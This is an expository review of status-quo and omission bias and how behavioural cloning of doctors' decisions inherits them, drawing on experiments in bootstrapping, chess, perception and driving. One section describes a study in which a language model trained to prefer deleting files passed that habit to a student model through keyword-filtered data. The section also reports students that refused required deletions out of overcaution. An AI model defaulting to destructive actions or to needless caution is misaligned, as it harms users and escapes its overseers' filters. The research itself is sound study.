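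When asked the original car question, students favoured whichever colour the dealer already had available, but Xiao and colleagues found little or no such effect in their replication. They point out that changing the colour is free, the result is certain, and people have clear tastes in colour. The dealer had also imposed the colour only two days earlier, so buyers had little reason to feel attached to it. The replication did not vary these features separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered. If clear preferences weaken the bias, doctors will show it most when they are unsure what is best, which is also when an agent is most likely to fall back on its default.

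### Real choices with an option already in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees. Only about 3% switched plans in a typical year. They may have stayed because they liked their plans, so the researchers compared them with new staff, who had no plan to keep. The table gives the share in each age group who had Blue Cross/Blue Shield, the dominant plan in 1980, before several rivals arrived.

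| Age | First enrolled in 1985 or 1986 | First enrolled before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

People would have had to switch about ten times as often for the two groups' choices to be close. Some of the gap may reflect good reasons, however, because Blue Cross/Blue Shield let members choose their doctors, and someone who had seen the same doctor for many years had more to lose by leaving than a new arrival did.

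Employees switched plans more readily when the alternative was familiar. When a cheaper version of the same plan appeared in 1985, 466 members switched to it. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, a later experimental study, suggests that dissimilarity between options may be an important cause of the bias. If so, hospital records would understate doctors' support for switching to an unfamiliar drug more than their support for a small change in dose, and a default learned from those records would be biased more strongly against switching drugs than against changing the dose.

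Similar people can make opposite choices when they are given different defaults. Xiao and colleagues describe a study by Johnson and colleagues (1993) of car insurance in two American states, which differed in the coverage drivers got unless they chose otherwise. In Pennsylvania, where drivers started with the full right to sue, 75% kept it rather than give up part of it for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay more to get the full right, only 20% chose it. An agent that learned its default action from drivers in one state would recommend the opposite of an agent that learned from drivers in the other, and nobody could tell from either state's records alone that the insurance default was responsible.

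### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. People then gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. Among this group, the average answer was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

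A person who tolerates at most 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children would refuse a vaccine that kills 6, which means accepting 4 extra deaths per 10,000. A default that copied this refusal for a million children would lead to 400 extra deaths.

People were more reluctant to vaccinate when Ritov and Baron told them that the vaccine killed only children in a certain risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who was in the group. Telling them the same about deaths from the disease made no difference. Missing information made people less willing to act but not less willing to do nothing. Hospital records could contain the same asymmetry if doctors worry more about which patients a drug might harm than about which patients might be harmed by going without it.

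Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested whether people judge harm from action and harm from inaction differently, using pairs of stories with the same motives and consequences. In one pair, a tennis player knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill. He either recommends it or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Ten of 33 people judged the recommendation to be worse, and nobody judged the silence to be worse. Most people saw no difference and so did not share the bias, but because nobody had the opposite bias, the group's average judgment is still more lenient towards inaction.

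Critics objected that people might treat a story's two endings, harm through action and harm through inaction, differently only because they could compare them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed each of 313 people only one ending per story. People who read about harm through action still rated it as more immoral, by about 0.46 standard deviations. They also saw the person who acted as more responsible for the harm and more as its cause.

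*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, estimates the overall bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It found some signs that journals had published positive results selectively, though the effect survived most corrections. An earlier version by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, drew on the same number of samples and articles, but Yeung's summary of it gives an estimate of 0.80. The estimated size of the bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers analyse a small set of studies.

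The published meta-analysis also found stronger effects for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. A learned default copies decisions, so the pooled figure probably overstates the bias it would inherit directly. Blame could still affect the recorded decisions indirectly if doctors avoid acting because they expect others to judge them harshly.

Ritov and Baron found that people favoured action when they saw the decision maker as responsible for those affected, so the bias can reverse. The earlier version of the meta-analysis also lists high responsibility among the conditions that may weaken the preference for inaction. Doctors are responsible for their patients, so some wards may treat too much instead of too little, and a default trained on those wards would inherit the tendency to overtreat. None of these experiments observed doctors prescribing, so they don't show whether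 doctors favour action or inaction.

### Telling the two biases apart

Keeping the current arrangement usually means doing nothing, so evidence for status-quo bias may be evidence for omission bias, or the reverse. Separating them requires a situation that changes unless somebody acts, such as a hospital treatment order that expires after a week if no doctor renews it. A doctor with only an omission bias would tend to let the order lapse, even though that changes the treatment, while a doctor with only a status-quo bias would tend to renew it to keep the treatment the same.

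Xiao and colleagues cite experiments by Schweitzer (1994) and by Baron and Ritov (1994) as some evidence that the preference for inaction and the preference for the status quo operate independently. If they do, a learned default will depend partly on how the hospital's software handles orders. Where orders continue until someone stops them, both biases favour continuing treatment, and the records will contain too many cases of drugs being continued for too long. Where orders expire, the preference for inaction favours letting treatment lapse while the preference for the status quo favours renewing it, and the records could contain too many lapses. An agent that moves from the first kind of hospital to the second can't simply reuse its default, because doing nothing no longer has the same effect on the patient.

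### Why people stay put

Keeping the status quo is sometimes sensible. Changing a treatment can cost money, require extra monitoring or upset a patient who has adjusted to it. If these drawbacks outweigh the benefit, a doctor or an agent should leave the treatment unchanged. Uncertainty can also justify keeping a treatment that works well enough, because another might make the patient worse.

A preset option may also carry information. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that someone asked about a safety budget could reasonably assume that whoever set the current split had good reason for it. A doctor who inherits a patient from a colleague may think the same about the prescription. This reasoning weakens when everyone relies on it. If five doctors in turn leave an order alone because each trusts the one before, the records show five apparent endorsements that all rest on the first doctor's judgement.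 Training a model to imitate those records would treat each endorsement as separate evidence for the order.

The effort of reconsidering the options can also justify sticking with the status quo. A doctor with 40 patients can't reconsider every drug every day, but an automated agent could do this easily, so it has much less reason to leave earlier choices alone. An agent that copied the doctor's inaction would be using a shortcut that made sense only because the doctor was short of time.

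Other explanations give less reason to favor inaction. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, linked the bias to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Compared with the current treatment, an alternative that is better in one respect and worse in another then looks like a bad trade. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that did not describe the options as gains or losses, so loss aversion is probably not the whole explanation.

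People may also prefer inaction because they want to avoid regret. In many experiments, including some by Ritov and Baron in 1992, people expected or reported more regret when a bad outcome followed from action than from inaction. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby at home during a 15-minute errand but would readily take the child along in the car, although the drive is arguably more dangerous. In stories used by Jamison and colleagues, however, people thought that a character who caused harm by omission would feel slightly more regret than one who caused it by action. But those characters meant to do harm, and people tended to attribute less regret to characters whose harm seemed more intentional, so the result provides little evidence about the regret a well-meaning doctor would feel.

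Fear of blame is a separate motive for inaction. Doctors who are confident that a change would help can still avoid it because they would have to answer for a bad result. That may be a sound reason for the doctor, but it doesn't help the patient. An agent that copies the doctor's inaction protects someone who is no longer making the decision.

Some reluctance to act may come from a moral rule that people would defend. Baron and Goodwin (2020) explain in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in standard moral dilemmas, the option with the better consequences requires an act that harms someone, and following the rule means not acting. A doctor who refuses to risk killing one patient to save two others may be following such a rule deliberately. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle questions such as whether a default should follow the rule too.

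### What an unchanged order leaves in the log

Suppose a hospital's log shows that doctors left 90 of 100 similar orders unchanged. If doctors reviewed a share $r$ of the orders and left a share $k$ of those as they were, then

$$\Pr(\text{unchanged}) = (1-r) + r\,k.$$

The log gives only the left-hand side, 0.9. Doctors may have reviewed every order and kept 90% of them, or reviewed a fifth and kept half, or reviewed a tenth and changed all of those. Even knowing $k$ would not reveal whether a doctor who left an order alone thought it was right. Three imaginary wards could produce the same log:

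| | Never reviewed | Reviewed and judged right | Judged wrong but left for fear of blame | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Ward B | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ward C | 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Behavioural cloning learns to leave these orders unchanged with probability 0.9 on all three wards, but the right default actions differ. On ward A, there is a good case for leaving the orders alone. On ward B, doctors looked at only 20 of the orders, so the agent would do better to ask a doctor to review the other 80. Doctors may have picked the 20 because something looked wrong, so the other 80 probably need changing less often. On ward C, the doctors thought that 30 of the orders should change.

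In real decisions, too, people often keep the status quo without a particular reason. In 1986, a pension fund for American teachers and academics surveyed its members about how they split their contributions between bonds and shares. Members could change the split once a year for free, but only 28% had ever done so. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that most of those who changed had a reason, while very few of the others had a particular reason for not changing. Only one in three thought their original split was an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. A default learned from these accounts would be to keep the split, with members' guesses treated as expert choices.

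Inaction can also follow from a mistaken belief rather than a dislike of acting. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against vaccinating children against whooping cough. Of the 103 people who replied, 43 had not vaccinated their children or would not. These 43 were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. A parent who held this belief would have the same vaccination record as one who thought the vaccine safer but could not bear to risk causing harm. Better information might change only the first parent's mind.

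A high rate of inaction does not prove a bias either. In another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, students chose the size of an airline's fleet for two years in a row, with a good economic forecast for one year and a bad one for the other. In the simplest version, about four in five kept their first choice, but the order of the forecasts had no statistically significant effect. In a version with more options in the second year, 87% chose a large fleet for the good year when it came first, but only 66% did when it followed the bad year. Detecting the bias required comparing people who had the same forecast but different starting points.

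Hospitals could make a similar comparison between new and existing patients. If doctors start new patients on a low dose but leave similar existing patients on a high one, this suggests that some high doses persist only because patients are already on them. A designer could then estimate the default from first prescriptions instead of continued ones. But the two groups must be alike in other respects, and people who have tolerated a high dose for a year may differ from those who have never taken the drug.

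Recording whether anyone opened an order would separate ward B from the other two, but not ward A from ward C. To tell those two apart, the designer could ask doctors to type a reason whenever they leave an order alone, but the answers may be unreliable, since people tend to find or even invent reasons for decisions they have already made, as Xiao and colleagues note. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that pension statements compare the possible splits without marking the one the member already has. Specialists reassessing a sample of orders to measure doctors' bias could likewise work without seeing the current order. That order would then not influence their choices, but they would also ignore the real drawbacks of changing it, which the designer would have to account for separately.

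## Training experiments on what a copy of human judgement keeps

Psychologists were using simple formulas to copy expert judgement long before anyone cloned behaviour with a neural network. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using such formulas to work out how corn judges made their decisions. By the 1970s researchers were testing whether the formulas could replace the experts, a practice called judgemental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical method of resampling data). The formulas often did better than the experts because they removed noise. Noise is the part of human error that matters least for a default, so this result offers only limited encouragement for learned defaults.

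### Formulas that beat the experts

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients whose clinics had diagnosed them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated the patients in 11 steps from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. In modern terms, this is behavioural cloning with a very simple model.

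He then measured how well the ratings and the formulas' outputs correlated with the diagnoses:

| | People | Formulas copied from them |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

A weighted sum fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Each psychologist's formula also tended to be more accurate than the psychologist when Goldberg built it from a small set of patients and tested it on new ones. Dawes (1979) reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that 26 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their own formulas.

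An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement explains how a copy can beat its original:

$$r_{\text{person}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e.$$

$R_e$ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum. $G$ measures how closely the person's weights match the best ones. $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the person's ratings, so it falls when the person is inconsistent. $C$ measures any valid judgement that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that a combination of two scores means something that neither score means alone.

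For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The formula therefore scores $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. Inconsistency lowers the person's score by 0.07 from there, and the second term raises it by about 0.05. The formula loses the real skill in that second term, but it still scores slightly higher than the person because removing the inconsistency has a larger effect.

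The third row of the table is the most relevant to a default learned from many people. Averaging 29 ratings had already cancelled much of the noise, so the formula had little left to remove. It also lost some of the raters' skill, and did slightly worse than the averaged ratings. A hospital that pools thousands of doctors' decisions has likewise already cancelled much of the noise, so it can't expect a formula to provide that gain again.

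Other studies mostly agree with Goldberg's. Dawes reports that he found the same effect in 1971 with applicants to graduate school at the University of Oregon, and that Wiggins and Kohen found it that year for every judge in their study of predictions of students' grades. The only published exception he knew of was a 1976 study by Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and their formulas classified 72% correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas then beat their loan officers.

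Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to their judgements. These figures come from a working paper; the published version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

### Why shared bias stays

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the best possible weighted sum of the cues had an average accuracy of 0.79, so perfect consistency closed less than half of the gap between people and that sum. The rest of the gap comes from people giving the cues the wrong weights, and a formula fitted to a person's judgements copies those weights. People's weights also matched the best ones less closely on tasks with more than three cues (0.71 against 0.88), and a prescription involves far more than three.

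Some wrong weights are personal quirks that would cancel out if many people's judgements were averaged. But when Goldberg averaged the ratings of 29 psychologists, $G$ rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, and the formula fitted to the averaged ratings stayed at 0.33, well below 0.46. Most of the remaining error was probably common to the psychologists.

These studies could not have detected a shared bias that shifts every rating by the same amount. A correlation measures whether higher ratings go with worse cases, and adding a constant to every rating doesn't change it. If all doctors order 2 mg too much, their orders can still correlate perfectly with the right doses. In Goldberg's study, the rating format also fixed how many patients fell at each step, so no psychologist could lean towards calling patients psychotic. For a default action, this kind of bias is often the main worry. A formula could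 rank orders perfectly by how urgently they need changing and still change far too few of them, as the doctors it copied did.

The same applies to unequal treatment. A program that selects medical students by copying past assessors can be just as unfair as they were, even if it is more consistent than any of them.

Dawes's own admissions data suggest that the experts' weights may not have been very useful. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, although only 23 students had usable committee ratings. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings for the full group of 111. According to Dawes, the committee's contribution was knowing which things to look at. A designer could likewise ask doctors which facts about a patient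 matter, without copying how often they act.

A model fitted to outcomes doesn't copy the weight people give to each factor, but human decisions still affect which outcomes it can learn from. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions to jail or release defendants before trial with an algorithm's predictions of what those defendants would do if released. The researchers could observe crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. Hospital records similarly contain few outcomes for treatment changes that doctors rarely make.

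### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) again tested whether a copy can beat its demonstrators, this time with neural networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move in games from the online chess site Lichess. The models saw only the earlier moves, never the board or the rules, and each was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

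The improvement depended on how the researchers turned the model's probabilities into moves. If $k$ experts contribute equally to the data and all face the same positions, a perfect copy plays the average of their policies:

$$\bar f(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid s).$$

Its expected reward is then the average of theirs, which can't exceed the reward of the best expert. So a model that samples faithfully from what it learned can't surpass everyone it learned from, at least under these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered the temperature, a setting $\tau$ that sharpens the probabilities before the model picks a move. In its usual form,

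$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's move probabilities unchanged. When $\tau$ is near zero, the model almost always takes its most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

As with doctors' orders, the vote removes scattered mistakes but always repeats a mistake that most experts make. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature lets a copy outperform its source when a single expert is right apart from random mistakes, and when several experts are each good in a different area and random elsewhere. Neither case includes an error that most experts share.

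The paper suggests that less diverse play is a likely explanation for the 1500 limit. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player with noise added, but the same may not be true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the data that included stronger players. The paper did not test the explanation by changing diversity alone.

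If this is right, a copy can have less room to improve on its demonstrators when they are better. Doctors who trained under the same guidelines may make few random mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are shared. A default copied from them would be better than one copied from poor doctors, but a majority vote may not improve it further.

The gain in chess was also uneven. Across 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning after a move by about 2 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions. A hospital that checked only the average effect of its default could miss rare large effects, good or bad.

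Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts that were each given part of a web of facts. They distinguish skill denoising, which the chess models did, from skill selection and skill generalization, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help. Because the experts are simulated, the results provide little evidence about errors that human professionals share.

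### Fifty people and a network that copied them

Majority voting has a drawback that the chess experiments were not designed to measure. Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured it in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with known answers on which people had a very small bias.

Fifty people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array stayed on the screen for half a second, and the person then said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The bias was strongest in the first block of trials, at nearly 57%, and fell to about 52% afterwards.

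Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on the resulting 5,000 answers and gave it 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Labels correct | Tilt towards "sad" in labels | Network correct | Tilt in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
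| True answers with a slight tilt | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network trained on random answers called every array sad. The same three-point tilt in the labels stayed at three points in the trained network's answers when the labels were otherwise accurate, but grew to the maximum possible when they were random.

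This happens because a classifier picks the most likely answer. When the labels are random, nothing in the faces helps to predict them, and the best estimate for every array is a 53% chance of "sad". A network that always says "sad" matches 53% of the labels, while one that says "sad" at random 53% of the time matches only about 50.2%, since $0.53^2 + 0.47^2 = 0.502$. Always picking the most likely answer therefore scores better on the training objective, and a slight majority in the labels becomes a fixed rule. When the labels are accurate, the faces usually determine the answer, so a small bias rarely affects it.

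With the temperature formula above, a 53% majority becomes 56% at $\tau = 0.5$, about 77% at $\tau = 0.1$ and practically 100% at $\tau = 0.01$. The setting that removed blunders from the chess models would similarly enlarge the majority in any near-even split.

The row for people's answers is the strongest evidence here against the hope that bootstrapping will remove bias from a default. The network was slightly more accurate than the people it copied, 66% against 63%, but five times as biased. Someone who checked only its accuracy would have concluded that it improved on its demonstrators.

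A learned default often handles cases where the recorded facts don't settle what to do and doctors' choices look close to random. If doctors leave 53% of 10,000 such orders unchanged, they change the other 4,700. A default that always takes the most likely action changes none. It turns the doctors' slight reluctance to change orders into a rule of never changing them, even though the log it learned from shows no strong preference.

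Sampling from the learned probabilities would keep the split at 53 to 47, but it would also pick treatments partly by chance. A designer could instead have the agent ask a doctor whenever no action has a probability of at least, say, 70%. Doctors would then decide the near-even cases, but they would get more requests for help. Choosing the threshold means judging how much noise and delay a ward can tolerate.

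#### People who worked with the network

Glickman and Sharot then had new participants do the task alongside the network. Participants first answered on their own, and 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". On each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

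The participants' first answers, given before they saw the network's, also changed. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block with the network to 61.4% in the last. The participants had almost no bias at the start and acquired one from a network that had exaggerated the bias of other people.

When people took the network's place, studying the first group's answers and then judging new arrays, they said "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53%. Participants who then worked with those people's answers showed no significant rise in bias. Telling participants that the network was a person weakened its effect, and telling them that human answers came from an AI produced some bias where there had been none. The network's stronger bias and people's readiness to defer to a machine both seem to have contributed to the rise in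 bias among participants who worked with the network.

In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated what share of dots moved to the right, with help from simple algorithms. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates, and an accurate algorithm reduced their errors. The two effects were about the same size, but participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. In a third experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, and after seeing them people became more likely to pick a white man as the probable manager.

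This weakens a common safeguard for default actions, which is that people can override them. In a hospital, doctors who see a biased default's choices all day may come to share its bias, and their later decisions would then enter the records used for the next version. The stages of Glickman and Sharot's experiment cover one cycle of this process, with volunteers making quick perceptual judgements. Doctors who have hours to think and are responsible for a patient may resist the bias better, but testing this would require measuring how they decide before and after the default is introduced.

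The people in the first stage also became less biased with practice, but their answers from the early, more biased trials stayed in the training data. A default learned from those answers keeps the early habits until someone retrains it, even after the demonstrators have dropped them.

### Demonstrators of mixed quality

So far each demonstrator has counted equally. Robots often learn from people who steer them by remote control, and some of those people are much clumsier than others. The simplest remedy is to weight the behavioural-cloning loss by how good each demonstrator $i$ is:

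$$L_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,i)\sim D}\left[-w_i \log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

With equal weights this is ordinary behavioural cloning. Setting a weight to zero removes that person's demonstrations.

Suppose there is a class of prescriptions that doctors ought to change. Careful doctors wrote 30% of the records and change 60% of these orders. Hurried doctors wrote the other 70% and change 20%. The pooled records show changes in $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of cases, so a default that takes the most likely action leaves every order alone. If careful doctors get weight $w$ and hurried ones get 1, the default switches to changing the orders only when

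$$\frac{0.18\,w + 0.14}{0.3\,w + 0.7} > 0.5,$$

which requires $w$ to be greater than 7. Mild distrust of the hurried doctors makes no difference at all to what the agent does. Past that threshold it changes every order.

Choosing the weights is harder than using them. A designer who can't observe quality might measure it by agreement with other demonstrators, which is reasonable when errors are random but misleading when most people make the same error. In this example, it would favour the hurried majority and strengthen their bias.

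Outcomes are a better guide, but a person's record may be unstable. In Goldberg's data, the most accurate psychologist in one clinic's sample was often not the most accurate in another, and the formula modelled on the most accurate person was not always the most accurate formula. A hospital that trained its default on last year's best doctor could be copying someone who had been lucky or had seen easier patients. Averaging the better half of the doctors would reduce the effect of luck but keep any bias they share.

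Other methods are meant to outperform every demonstrator. In one, a person ranks the demonstrations, and an algorithm infers a reward that explains the ranking and optimises it. If clumsier demonstrations rank lower, the inferred reward may rate some behaviour above even the best demonstration. Another method is offline reinforcement learning, which includes Simão and colleagues' algorithms. Zhang and colleagues note that, unlike imitation, it needs reward labels and is often unstable to train.

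Both add information that the demonstrations lack, so they can in principle remove a shared bias, but they can also introduce one. Specialists with an omission bias would rank the cautious demonstrations higher, and the inferred reward would then favour inaction more strongly than any of the records do. Better weights don't help with causal confusion either, because even perfect demonstrators leave misleading cues in their records.

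### Habits that survive a filter

Designers who want to keep a known habit out of a model might delete every record that shows it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found that this can fail, though their demonstrator was a language model, not a person.

The researchers first trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files and closing accounts. This copy, the teacher, then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as reading files or producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including forms of "delete", "remove" and "clean". They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining plans.

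Dang and colleagues tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step like archiving. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, against 1.2% for the original model. The three training runs gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is a rough guide at best. They report smaller effects than in their first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks.

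Some of the increase had nothing to do with deletion. The teacher's short plans also taught students to commit to one action straight away. Dang and colleagues separated the two effects with students of harmless teachers, and with a setting in which the agent could look things up and act over several turns:

| Student's teacher | Destructive first, single plan | Destructive first, several turns | Runs that ended in destruction, several turns |
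|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When they could investigate, the students of harmless teachers chose destructive actions hardly more often than the original model did, but the student of the deleting teacher still chose them in a quarter of runs.

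The habit appeared mainly when instructions were ambiguous. Dang and colleagues write that the student's "default action under ambiguity shifts destructive". When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students nearly always obeyed, and the rate of destructive actions was 0 to 3% in almost every condition and 14% in one. A safety test made up of clear prohibitions would have missed most of the problem.

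An exaggerated preference for caution also passed from teacher to student. When deletion was the correct action, students of the teacher that preferred reversible actions took the reversible option 83% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. The researchers had not filtered reversible actions out of the plans, so this may be ordinary imitation. Even so, a default that looks harmless often kept the students from doing what the task required.

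A second language model checked the filtered plans for hints of deletion and removed one plan out of 1,200, but the transfer of the habit did not fall. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carries the habit. The plans that survived filtering showed slightly milder actions than the comparison teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. One possibility is that training on any of the teacher's output pulls the student towards the teacher because both begin as the same model. Another is that the filter leaves a trace in the data, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and some harmless tasks disappeared completely.

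Only the second explanation could apply directly to human demonstrators, because they do not share a starting network with their copy. Suppose a hospital worries that its agent might stop drugs too readily, so it removes every record in which a doctor stopped one. In all the remaining records the doctor chose to continue the drug, so a default cloned from those records never stops one. Each remaining record would look fine to an auditor, but the agent would have no examples of what to do when a drug is harming someone.

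The result matters more when AI systems become the demonstrators. A hospital might learn its first default from doctors and later train a smaller, cheaper agent on that default's logs. If the first default leaned strongly towards inaction, filtering the logs might not stop the second agent from learning the same lean. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspecting the data. Tests of a default should include cases where acting is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because an agent that never acts would pass any test that counted only harmful actions.

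## Simulated driving and control, where copies mistake cues for causes

A copy can acquire a reluctance to act that its demonstrator never had. The clearest examples come from simulated cars and robots, where the demonstrator is often a program whose rules the researchers know. The reluctance comes from causal confusion, or mistaking a cue for a cause. Very often the cue is a trace of what the demonstrator was already doing, so a copy that follows it keeps doing whatever it did a moment ago, which looks like status-quo bias to an observer.

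### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one has the dashboard covered in its images. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, but when that network drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes.

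An invented example shows how hard this fault can be to detect. A camera takes ten pictures a second, and in 10,000 pictures the driver brakes 50 times, for two seconds each time. A light in each picture shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. A network that brakes whenever the light is on makes two mistakes each time, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops, so it is right 99% of the time. It would do equally well on new recordings of the same driver, but on the road it would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started. A network that watched for pedestrians and agreed with the driver 97% of the time would score lower on the test but be far safer.

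De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The driver's last action and the last state of the road both affect the contents of the next picture. Some of those contents, such as a pedestrian, affect the driver's next action. They call contents that do not, such as the brake light, nuisance variables. The light still predicts the next action, because a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is usually still braking. When the network takes over, its own actions replace the driver's in the graph, so the light no longer indicates what the driver would do.

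Behavioural cloning estimates how likely an action is when a cue is present. A policy that acts for itself needs to know how likely the action would be if somebody set the cue, which statisticians write with the operator $\mathrm{do}$. In the invented recordings,

$$p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.95, \qquad p(\text{brake} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on})) = 0.10.$$

The driver is braking in 95% of the pictures that show the light on. If a mechanic switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking during only 10% of those moments, the usual rate.

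De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari video games by letting the copy see the demonstrator's previous action. In the games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Copies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the copy that saw the number predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

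They also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the recorded actions, so lower is better.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out records | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
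| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The table gives no units for the driving measures, and the spreads are wide, so the exact ratios mean little. But the network that predicted worse scored better on all three measures.

Hospital records contain the same kind of cue, since yesterday's decision about an order predicts today's. If doctors change an order on one day in 20, a copy that leaves it alone because they did so the day before can agree with them about 95% of the time. A designer who chose a default by its accuracy on held-out records might well choose this copy. Once the agent took over, each day it left the order alone would lead it to do the same the next day.

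### A car that does not start again

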